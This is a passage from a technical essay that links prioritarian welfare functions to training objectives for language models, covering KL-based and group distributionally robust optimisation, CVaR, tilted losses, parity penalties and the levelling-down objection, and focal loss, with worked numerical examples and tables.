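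2. Add a multiplier η for the condition that the shares sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero. This gives ℓᵢ − τ(log(n qᵢ) + 1) − η = 0, so qᵢ is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ). Dividing by the sum of these exponentials turns them into shares.

3. Let M be the mean of exp(ℓᵢ/τ) over the prompts. Then log(n qᵢ) = ℓᵢ/τ − log M. Putting this into the adversary's objective cancels the average loss and leaves τ log M.

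4. The developer trains the model to make τ log M as small as possible. Since the logarithm is increasing, this ranks models in the same way as the sum of exp(ℓᵢ/τ), with smaller sums better. Replacing ℓᵢ with 1 − sᵢ only adds a constant factor, so the best model is the one that maximises the sum of −exp(−sᵢ/τ).

The last expression is the prioritarian sum with an exponential g. For a fixed τ, the two objectives rank all models identically. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) proves the formula for the shares and shows that the adversary has only one best mix, because the KL divergence is strictly convex. *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification* (2021) obtains the same expression for a mix of possible labels rather than a mix of training examples.

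In the running example with τ = 0.2, the adversary gives the three prompts shares of 87, 12 and 1.6 per cent. The average loss under this mix is 0.84, and subtracting a penalty of 0.13 gives 0.71. Subtracting this from one gives 0.29, the equally-distributed equivalent for this g.

The match concerns rankings, and people can have different reasons for the same ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes rankings from the reasons for them, and notes that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. The exponential rule can be written in a similar way. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) shows that it equals the average loss plus τ times a KL divergence that measures how uneven the weights are, which in the example is 0.50 plus 0.21. Cousins likewise cautions that robustness and fairness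 are deeply related but not the same. Those reasons affect how to choose τ. A developer worried about changing usage should base it on how far the mix of requests could plausibly move, while one who thinks low chances matter in themselves should base it on how many right answers raising those chances is worth.

Training on small batches can break the equivalence. If the code makes the weights sum to 1 within each batch, two prompts at 0.1 in one batch each get a weight of one half, and so do two prompts at 0.9 in another. The hard prompts then get no priority over the easy ones. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which applies exponential weights in preference training, partly reduces this problem. Every processor collects the losses from all the others and computes its weights relative to the whole batch. A developer who wants the exact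 prioritarian sum can instead divide exp(ℓᵢ/τ) by the same constant in every batch.

### A fixed limit on the mix

Many DRO methods use a limit instead of a penalty. The adversary may choose any mix whose KL divergence from the even mix is at most some number c. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a standard duality result to handle such limits. For KL divergence, the highest average loss the adversary can reach is the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of

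λc + λ log(mean of exp(ℓᵢ/λ)).

The weights are still exponential, but with λ in place of τ. The minimisation determines λ, so λ depends on every loss in the dataset and separability fails.

Suppose the limit is 0.143. If three prompts have pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the solution is λ = 0.58, and the first prompt has twice the weight of the second. If the third pass rate were 0.5 instead, λ would be 0.37 and the first prompt would have 2.9 times the weight of the second. An update that raises the first pass rate by 0.01, lowers the second by 0.025 and leaves the third unchanged therefore lowers the objective in the first case but raises it in the second. With a fixed τ, the ratio between the first two weights would be the same in both cases.

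The failure of separability may be acceptable. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist attacks that try to extract harmful answers, using a KL limit and a small penalty for numerical stability. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time with λ fixed at 5, 36.9 per cent when training adjusted λ gradually from that value, and 20.6 per cent when the method solved for λ afresh at every step. The same training without weights gave 44.1 per cent. However, the freshly solved λ quickly fell much lower, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adapting λ and how much from steeper weights. The test also used only 40 harmful requests. Raising the KL limit to about 0.1 helped, but beyond that attacks succeeded more often, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to too much weight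 on a few high-loss examples.

A penalty does not guarantee separability either, since the result depends on how one measures distance between mixes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, lists several alternatives to KL divergence, including the Pearson divergence, which is the average of (n qᵢ − 1)². As long as no share reaches zero, penalising this divergence gives each prompt a weight that rises linearly with its loss minus the mean loss. With a penalty factor of 0.4, the weights in the running example are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Raising the third prompt's loss to 0.5 shifts the mean, which changes the ratio between the first two weights from 1.5 to 1.6.

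### Weighting by rank

CVaR averages the loss over a fixed fraction of the prompts, those with the worst scores. For the worst two thirds of the running example, the weights are ½, ½ and 0. For the worst third they are 1, 0 and 0, which is the pure worst-case rule. Worst-group training applies this worst-case rule to the average losses of groups. In DRO terms, if CVaR averages over the worst fraction α, the adversary may raise any prompt's share of the mix to at most 1/α times its original value.

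CVaR ignores scores above the cut-off. If the prompt at 0.9 rose to 1 or fell to 0.6, the average over the worst two thirds would not change. That violates strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if someone gains and no one loses. Below the cut-off, CVaR gives worse prompts no priority over better ones, so the prompts at 0.1 and 0.5 have equal weights.

Scoring a model by its average score on the worst prompts also violates separability, because whether an update counts as an improvement can depend on a prompt that the update did not affect. Suppose there are four prompts, the developer averages the worst half, and an update moves two of the scores from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.5. If the other two prompts are both at 0.9, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they are at 0.1 and 0.9, it rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

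A method described as using CVaR may not favour hard prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that scores each prompt by the average reward of its worst responses, then averages these scores over prompts. Suppose a right response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the worst 20 per cent of responses count, and we leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The three prompts then score 0, 0 and 0.5. Slightly raising the success rate on either of the first two leaves its score at 0, because wrong responses still fill the worst fifth. Raising the success rate on the third by 0.01 raises its score by 0.05. This objective protects users from occasional bad responses, but here it directs effort to the prompt the model already handles best.

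Some philosophers defend rank weights that leave nobody out, as in the generalised Gini rule. In *Relative priority*, Buchak (2022) argues that the good of the relatively worse off counts for more in the overall good because of their relative position. One of her examples gives three people weights of 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. She denies that this makes inequality bad in itself. A person's good is like a link in a chain, whose strength does not depend on the other links even though its contribution to the chain's strength does. Maximin, which considers only the worst off, is the extreme case of her view, and CVaR is a borderline case because some of its weights are zero and others are equal.

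Buchak's view and Parfit's lead to very different weights when scores are close together. If the three pass rates were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, Buchak's weights would still be 5, 3 and 1, whereas Atkinson's at ε = 1 would differ by at most 4 per cent. With a handful of sampled responses per prompt, the order of such close pass rates is mostly noise, so a developer using Buchak's weights would assign them almost at random.

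Giving up separability is coherent. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, notes that the Pigou-Dalton principle and separability are logically independent, and considers the case for Pigou-Dalton stronger, although he accepts both. The best-known argument for separability is Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. It would be relevant if the value of a new life depended on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The argument seems even stronger for prompts, because we have reason to assess a society's overall good, whereas a training set is just whatever the developer collected. Under rank weights, adding a thousand easy requests for limericks could change how a gain on a chemistry question compares with a gain on a legal one.

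### Tilted losses and CVaR since 2019

Machine learning researchers proposed both approaches before language models became the main use for them. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) replaces the average loss with (1/t) log(mean of exp(tℓᵢ)), which is the DRO formula above with t = 1/τ, and calls t the tilt. A tilt near zero gives the average loss, and a very large one gives the worst loss. A negative tilt gives high losses less weight, which helps when they come from faulty data. For a small positive tilt, the objective is roughly the average loss plus half the tilt times the variance of the losses.

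Statisticians and risk theorists used the formula before Li and colleagues studied it as a general training objective. They reported in 2021 that training with it took up to two to three times as long as training with the average loss. They proved that a slight increase in the tilt reduces the variance of the losses for a class of simple models, but that class excludes neural networks, for which they had only experiments.

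Later theory has mostly strengthened the case for negative tilts. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, prove bounds for negative tilts on performance on new data and on the effect of outliers. The positive tilt is still used in the preference and safety training described above, usually under the name KL-based DRO. *DataFlex* (2026) also reports that a related method for language models, which gives more weight to samples with higher losses, improved convergence and overall performance.

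*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) found that the standard way of minimising CVaR fails when training deep networks on small batches, probably because each batch contains few examples from the worst share, which makes the gradients noisy. The paper proposed AdaCVaR, which starts by sampling examples evenly and gradually samples the difficult ones more often, until it is minimising CVaR. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still used AdaCVaR as a point of comparison, re-implementing it with the original sampler settings.

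A null result suggests that the choice of g may have less effect than expected. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used a model to write candidate statements and ranked them by how much a group of people would agree with each. Changing the ranking rule from the mean of the agreement scores to their product or minimum did not have the predicted effect on the group's welfare. One likely reason is that the candidates with the highest mean also tended to have high minimums, so there was little trade-off between the two.

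### The scale of the score

A value of ε or τ can't be interpreted until the developer defines the score. The table applies the same rule, g(s) = −exp(−s/2), to the pass rate p, to log p, and to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Each entry is the weight on a small gain in the pass rate, relative to the weight for the prompt with a pass rate of 0.9.

| Score | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.9 |
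|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| log p | 27 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1 |

The differences arise because the scales measure the same gain differently. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 is 0.05 in pass rate, 0.41 in log p and 0.46 in log-odds. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is 0.08 in pass rate, 0.09 in log p and 1.69 in log-odds, so on the log-odds scale the second gain is more than three times the first.

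Measuring benefits in log-odds can even reverse the priority. Under the rule in the table, the weight of a gain in pass rate falls until p reaches 0.75 and then rises, so a prompt at 0.99 has 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.9. The function is strictly concave in the log-odds, so the objective is prioritarian if equal steps in log-odds are equal benefits. They rarely are for users, because users get right answers at a rate of p.

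Rank weights depend less on scale, since all three scores put the prompts in the same order, but the gains they multiply still vary with the score used. For most purposes the pass rate is the best starting point. A developer who trains on log-probabilities can multiply each prompt's pass-rate weight by p to get its weight for a gain in log p. At ε = 1 every converted weight is 1, so the objective is the plain average of log p.

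### Setting the steepness with a leaky transfer

Adler calls a transfer leaky if the worse-off side gains less than the better-off side loses. A developer can set the steepness directly by deciding how much leakage to accept, that is, how much pass rate to give up on the prompt with a 0.9 pass rate for each unit gained on the prompt with a 0.1 pass rate.

Suppose the answer is three. With a thousand requests of each kind, it would then be acceptable to lose up to 30 correct responses on the easy prompt to gain 10 on the hard one. For small changes, the acceptable loss per unit of gain equals the ratio of the two priority weights. This ratio is 9^ε for Atkinson's family and exp(0.8/τ) for the exponential one, so a ratio of three gives ε = 0.5 or τ = 0.73.

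| Acceptable loss at 0.9 per unit gained at 0.1 | ε | Implied loss at 0.5 | τ | Implied loss at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.73 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| 81 | 2.00 | 25 | 0.18 | 9.0 |

To choose between the families, a developer who would give up three units at 0.9 to gain one at 0.1 should also say how many they would give up at 0.5 for the same gain. An answer near 2.2 fits the power function, and one near 1.7 fits the exponential. The rank rules fit few people's answers. For that gain, CVaR over the worst two thirds allows any loss at 0.9 but no more than one unit at 0.5. Cousins notes that the worst-case rule allows some transfer to a worse-off group no matter how inefficient it is.

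Many decisions do not require a precise value of ε. In the earlier choice between adding 0.05 to the prompt at 0.1 and adding 0.08 to the prompt at 0.9, any ε above about 0.23 favours the hard prompt.

Other people's answers are of limited help. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) estimates how averse survey respondents are to inequality and finds a median of 0.69 on a scale where 1 is neutral. This corresponds to an ε of about 0.3, or an acceptable loss of two units in the table. But the estimates vary widely and form two clusters, so the median describes few respondents well. The study also concerns inequality between people, not prompts.

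A developer can check the answer with a question about whole distributions. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) shows decision-makers an unequal distribution of a business metric, such as user sessions, and asks what total they would accept in exchange for a more equal one. In the running example, the developer would ask what single pass rate on all three prompts would be as good as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who would accept losing nine units to gain one should answer about 0.36 under either family. If they would refuse to go below 0.45, the two answers conflict, and they should reconsider the ratio before training on it.

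## Choosing between single prompts and groups of prompts

So far g has applied to the score of each prompt. A developer can instead apply it to the average score of a group of prompts, such as all those in one language, about law, or from one population of users. Every prompt in the group then has the same priority weight, which depends on the group's average.

### What averaging over a group gains and loses

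Averaging over a group of prompts makes the estimated pass rate less noisy. With eight responses to a single prompt whose pass rate is 0.1, the estimate p has a standard error of about 0.11, which is larger than the pass rate itself, so a weight of 1/p is close to useless. With eight responses to each of a hundred such prompts, the standard error of the group's average is about 0.01, and a weight based on that average is fairly stable.

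A group can also be a better proxy for people than a single prompt. The average score on Amharic prompts is close to the share of right answers received by someone who writes only in Amharic, and even an ex post prioritarian can apply g to that share. A group such as legal questions is a weaker proxy, because most people who ask a legal question also ask about many other things.

Using groups requires someone to label the prompts, and a prompt the model handles badly can get too little weight if the rest of its group does well. Suppose one group has nine prompts at a pass rate of 0.9 and one at 0.1, for an average of 0.82, and another has ten prompts at 0.6. If g is the logarithm and applies to single prompts, the prompt at 0.1 has a weight of 10 and those at 0.6 have a weight of 1.7. If g applies to the group averages, the weight of the prompt at 0.1 falls to 1.2, while the weight of those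 at 0.6 is still 1.7.

### Group DRO, step by step

The best-known method for groups, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), gives priority in its most extreme form by minimising the highest average loss of any group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a popular algorithm for it. As in other forms of DRO, an adversary picks the mix with the highest average loss, but here it mixes whole groups. No mix can have a higher average loss than the worst group in it, so the adversary puts all the weight on the worst group.

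The algorithm moves weight towards the worst group gradually because jumping to it at every step made earlier versions unstable. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives the weight update, with three steps in each round.

1. Compute the average loss Lₖ of each group k.
2. Multiply each group's weight qₖ by exp(ηLₖ), where η is a step size, and divide the results by their sum.
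3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, Σ qₖLₖ.

The table shows two updates with η = 1, assuming the gradient step between them helps group A and slightly harms group C.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Loss | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Weight × exp(loss) | 0.820 | 0.550 | 0.368 |
| Weight after first update | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 |
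| Loss after gradient step | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weight × exp(loss) | 0.950 | 0.521 | 0.259 |
| Weight after second update | 0.549 | 0.301 | 0.150 |

After one update from equal weights, these are the exponential weights of a prioritarian sum with temperature 1/η. But updates accumulate, so a group's weight depends on the sum of all its past losses. If the losses stayed at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio of A's weight to B's would grow from 1.8 to about 100 over the next twenty updates. Under a prioritarian sum with a fixed temperature, the ratio would stay constant.

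The accumulated losses also make the algorithm slow to adjust its weights. If A's loss now fell to 0.3 while B's stayed at 0.5, B's weight would take three more updates to catch up with A's.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed weights lead to the best worst-group model, so a developer could in principle find good weights once and keep them. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for that case the same paper gives an example in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

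### Why the gains vanished in large classifiers

The 2019 experiments used image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, which judged whether one sentence contradicted another. In each dataset, a shortcut gave the right answer for most examples. In Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, 95 per cent of the water birds in the training set appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a water bird on land.

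A classifier trained on the average loss until it fitted the training set labelled 97.3 per cent of new Waterbirds images correctly on average, but only 60.0 per cent in the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds but barely changed it on the other two datasets. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond celebrities were men, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with both methods.

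The reason is that both methods had reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on every group in training. When no group has any loss left, it doesn't matter how the algorithm weights them. The groups differed in how well the model generalised to new examples, but the training loss no longer reflected those differences.

Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the models from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7 per cent for group DRO and 37.8 per cent for training on the average loss. The penalty did not help BERT, but stopping training early did. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.7 per cent with group DRO and 66.0 per cent with the average loss. Average accuracy fell by one to three points with early stopping.

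Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that the effect of fixed weights can fade during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights made a large difference early on, but after a thousand passes through the data they had no clear relation to how often a network answered "dog". Fine-tuned BERT models behaved similarly. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), had broadly similar results.

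Zhai and colleagues explain this for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights on the examples change these multiples, but not the directions in which the parameters can move. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point reachable by such steps fits every example. Any weighting scheme that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at that point, as does training on the plain average. They extend the result to very wide neural networks, and show that regularisation changes the outcome only when it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

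Even where group DRO helped, simpler methods did nearly as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with sampling every group equally often and with discarding data until all groups were the same size. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not.

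| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI (BERT) | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding data | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO is clearly ahead only on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, and discarding data was seven times faster. The model trained on the average loss (first row) reached 85.5 per cent on Waterbirds, whereas the best such model in the 2019 comparison reached 63.7. Idrissi and colleagues tried fifty random settings for every method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data, which probably explains much of the difference. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group labels were therefore more useful for choosing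 among trained models than for training them.

An average can easily hide such differences. On the same four datasets, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that how classes were balanced greatly affected worst-group accuracy but changed average accuracy only modestly, except when balancing meant discarding data.

### What holds for language models in 2025 and 2026

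The argument about vanishing gains applies less to post-training that stops before the model fits all the training prompts. A reinforcement learning run that ends with many pass rates well below 1 still has losses to weight.

In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) treated each kind of reasoning task as a group and found that group DRO needed several changes. GRPO's own loss can't identify the worst task, because it can be zero both when all responses are wrong and when all are right, so they used average rewards instead. Nearly all the weight then went to whichever task was currently worst, and the model got little training on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, so they also made the weights depend on how fast each task was improving. Prompts whose responses all get the same reward contribute no gradient, so a task with many such prompts has less influence than its weight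 implies. Their sampler therefore keeps drawing prompts until those that do contribute a gradient match the intended proportions.

With these changes, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on nine tasks scored 16 points higher on its worst task than with standard GRPO, and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant that discards prompts whose responses all get the same reward. Both gains came at the setting that put the most emphasis on the worst task, and average accuracy fell as the emphasis grew. A 7-billion-parameter model reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25 per cent in 5.5 hours instead of 13.3. These gains are on tasks in the training mix, and Ramesh and colleagues leave robustness to other tasks for future work.

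Results are mixed when the groups are languages. *GRAPE* (2025) adapted the weights of target languages during pretraining and did better than uniform sampling on every low-resource language it tested. *Centurio* (2025), a study of instruction tuning for models that handle text and images in 100 languages, found no benefit in giving lower-resource languages more than an equal share of the non-English data. The two settings differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that the amount of data available in a language poorly predicts how much the model can still improve in it.

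Some reported gains may be noise. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied instructions that automatic optimisers had written for the language model Gemma 3 12B. Optimising instructions leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but researchers judge it as they judge fine-tuning, by accuracy on the worst group. On CivilComments, the best of 36 instructions raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. Even if none of the instructions had been better than the original, the best of them would have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average from noise alone.

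Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one instruction raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. A developer should therefore also track the group that was worst at the start. Four instructions produced significant gains on that group, but none of these gains held on either of two other language models.

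### Parity, minimax and prioritarian objectives on one case

Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.90 on English prompts and 0.50 on Amharic ones, with equal numbers of each. A developer can use at least three objectives to judge whether a change improves the model. A parity penalty takes the average score and subtracts λ times the gap between the groups. A minimax objective counts only the lower score, as group DRO does. A prioritarian sum adds up g(score) over the groups, with the logarithm as g here. The table uses λ = 1, and higher is better in every column.

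| Model | English | Amharic | Average − gap | Lower score | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.80 |
| Amharic improved | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.64 |
| Small gain, large loss | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 | −1.01 |
| English degraded | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |

The parity penalty ranks the fourth model highest, although it harms English speakers and helps nobody. Even the model that raises Amharic by ten points ranks below it. The minimax objective ranks the fourth model level with the present one, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the harm. It also ranks the third model above the present one, although that model loses 20 points in English to gain 2 in Amharic. The prioritarian sum ranks both the third and fourth models below the present one.

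The algebra shows when a parity penalty becomes dangerous. As long as English has the higher score, the average minus λ times the gap equals

(½ − λ) × English + (½ + λ) × Amharic.

Below λ = ½, both groups have positive weights and the objective is a generalised Gini rule. At λ = ½, English has zero weight, so the objective is minimax. Above ½, English has a negative weight, so making the English answers worse raises the objective even if nothing else changes.

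### The levelling-down objection

A parity penalty above that limit resembles the view that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit's levelling-down objection is that this view implies a misfortune is in one way good if it makes the better off as badly off as everyone else, even though nobody gains from it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites an extreme case from the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen. A lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard, and the equal outcome is that all three drown.

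Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. They say levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall, because people's well-being also matters. Critics must then argue that it isn't better in any respect. That argument relies on the claim that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone, which egalitarians can deny. Equality may also have good effects, such as reducing stigma.

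I think the reply succeeds as a defence of egalitarianism, but it gives little support for a large parity penalty. In the two-group case, a developer who values equality but would never accept pure levelling down must keep λ at ½ or below. A larger penalty is justified only if good answers for one group are bad for the other. This is sometimes true, as when both groups use the model to write applications for the same jobs, and better help for English speakers lowers everyone else's chances. But an Amharic speaker with a medical question gains nothing when English speakers get worse medical answers.

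Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate levelling down with a hypothetical system for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Flagging more borderline Black patients catches more of their cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, a developer can close it by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient. Standard methods tend to do both, because changing the least certain decisions in both groups equalises them with the least loss of overall accuracy.

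Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap narrowed because the worse-served group improved and the better-served group got worse. They acknowledge that these results don't show whether the gains required the losses. The usual reports give only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

Evidence from computer vision is more damning. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) found that many fairness methods for image classifiers reduced accuracy for every group, including the worst-off one. The gap between groups shrank because the best-served groups lost the most accuracy. The paper's explanation rests on the same fact that makes group weights fail: a large classifier fits its training set almost perfectly. The groups are therefore already equal on that set,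 and a parity penalty computed on it can't steer the classifier toward better accuracy for the worse-served group on new images. But making the classifier worse overall can still narrow the gap. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging fairness by the accuracy of the worst group, which they improved by generating additional, varied training images for that group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that every group must reach, instead of equal rates. This resembles the sufficientist rule and gives no credit for making results worse for better-served groups. The developer still has to decide where to set the minimum and what to do if the model can't reach it for some group.

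### Training without group labels

Developers often don't know which group a prompt's sender belongs to. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) tried to protect minority groups without group labels in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They worried about a feedback loop in which badly served users leave, the next training set contains less of their data, and the next model serves them even worse. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of training on the average loss, one group had almost disappeared.

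Their method is a form of DRO in which the adversary chooses a mix of individual examples. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, the developer can allow all mixes whose Pearson divergence from the training data is at most (1/α − 1)², which is 16 when α is 0.2. This set includes each group on its own, so the worst loss over the set is at least as high as the loss of any such group, whoever its members are.

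In practice, the developer can pick a threshold, ignore examples with losses below it, and minimise the average squared excess of the rest. With losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.4, the excesses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Squaring them gives the first example five times the weight of the second in the gradient, and the third gets none. Like CVaR, the method ignores the best-handled examples, but among the others it gives more weight to the worse ones.

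Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on simple autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They recruited 1,000 people to retype tweets with the systems' help, and used their survey answers to simulate which users would stay. Median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect. The result is encouraging, but user retention was only simulated, and the systems were far simpler than today's language models.

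Without labels, the method cannot distinguish a badly served group from a collection of unrelated hard or faulty examples. Its guarantee is loose when a group that does well on average has a few very high losses, because the method then puts its weight on those losses. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary's bad data can look just like data from a minority. They also consider the method unsuitable for decisions such as loans, where the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination. For a developer of a language model, using the method amounts to weighting single prompts again, with the same noise.

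### Choosing the groups is a value judgement

The same model can look fair or unfair depending on how the prompts are grouped. Suppose its pass rate is 0.9 on English medical questions and Amharic legal questions, but 0.3 on English legal questions and Amharic medical questions. If the four sets are the same size, both languages average 0.6 and so do both subjects. An objective that groups prompts by language alone, or by subject alone, would therefore give no group extra weight. A developer would have to group by both language and subject to see the sets at 0.3.

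The developer has to decide which differences matter, because no statistic can determine this. *RobustDebias* (2026), which applies group DRO to social bias in language models, assigns a sentence to the gender group if it contains gendered language and to the religion group if it contains religious terms. This grouping makes sense for changing how a model writes about people, but it is a poor choice for serving those people better, because many who write about a religion don't belong to it. In preference training, the groups may instead consist of annotators who disagree. In reinforcement learning, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, which may help training but doesn't identify anyone with a claim to priority.

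The labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with labels for wearing lipstick instead of gender, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9 per cent, compared to 86.7 per cent with the right labels and 37.8 per cent without group DRO.

The developer also has to decide whether a group's size should matter. Group DRO ignores size, so a group of 100 users with a pass rate of 0.40 takes priority over a group of 100,000 with a pass rate of 0.45. A prioritarian sum can multiply each group's g(score) by its number of users, so that splitting a group in two doesn't change the sum if both halves have the same score.

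Finer groups are also noisier. Marchenko and Somov found 17 significant worst-group gains when they treated all their MultiNLI examples as one group, and none when they split the same examples into ten random groups. This noise does the most harm to a worst-group objective. Suppose ten groups all have a true pass rate of 0.5, and the developer has 80 independent responses from each. The lowest measured pass rate will be about 0.41 on average. A worst-group objective would count only the group with that rate, although it is no worse than the others. A prioritarian sum with a logarithmic g would give that group's prompts only about 1.2 times the weight they should have.

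## Weighting in supervised fine-tuning

The standard loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is log loss, −log π, where the target probability π is the probability the model gives to the next token of the reference response. This loss is already prioritarian on the scale of π, with a logarithmic g (ε = 1) and a priority weight of 1/π.

Suppose the three prompts of the running example have one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The target probability then equals the pass rate, because it is the chance that one sampled answer is right. A developer who uses log loss therefore applies, perhaps unknowingly, the weights of 10, 2 and 1.1 that go with ε = 1.

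These weights partly offset the weak response of low-probability targets to changes in their logits. A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. A small rise in the target's logit raises π by π(1 − π) times as much, which is very little when π is near zero. Log loss multiplies this factor by 1/π, leaving 1 − π, so the gradient on the logit of a target with probability 0.001 has a size of 0.999. If every unit of π counted the same, the gradient would be about 0.001, and that target would have almost no effect on training.

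### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model grows confident in the right answer:

−(1 − π)^γ log π.

At γ = 0 this is log loss. The priority weight is the slope of the same expression without the leading minus sign. By the product rule, it is

(1 − π)^γ / π − γ(1 − π)^(γ − 1) log π.

The first term is the weight from log loss multiplied by the factor. The second term arises because raising π also shrinks the factor, and it adds weight because log π is negative. The table uses γ = 2.

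| Target probability | First term | Second term | Focal weight | Log-loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

Focal loss with γ = 2 raises the ratio between the highest and lowest weights from 9 to about 380. Most of the change comes from the easy prompt, which loses 97 per cent of its weight, while the hard prompt gains only 22 per cent. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) shows that focal loss gives an example more weight than log loss does only when the model's probability for the correct answer is below a threshold, which is about 0.3 at γ = 2.

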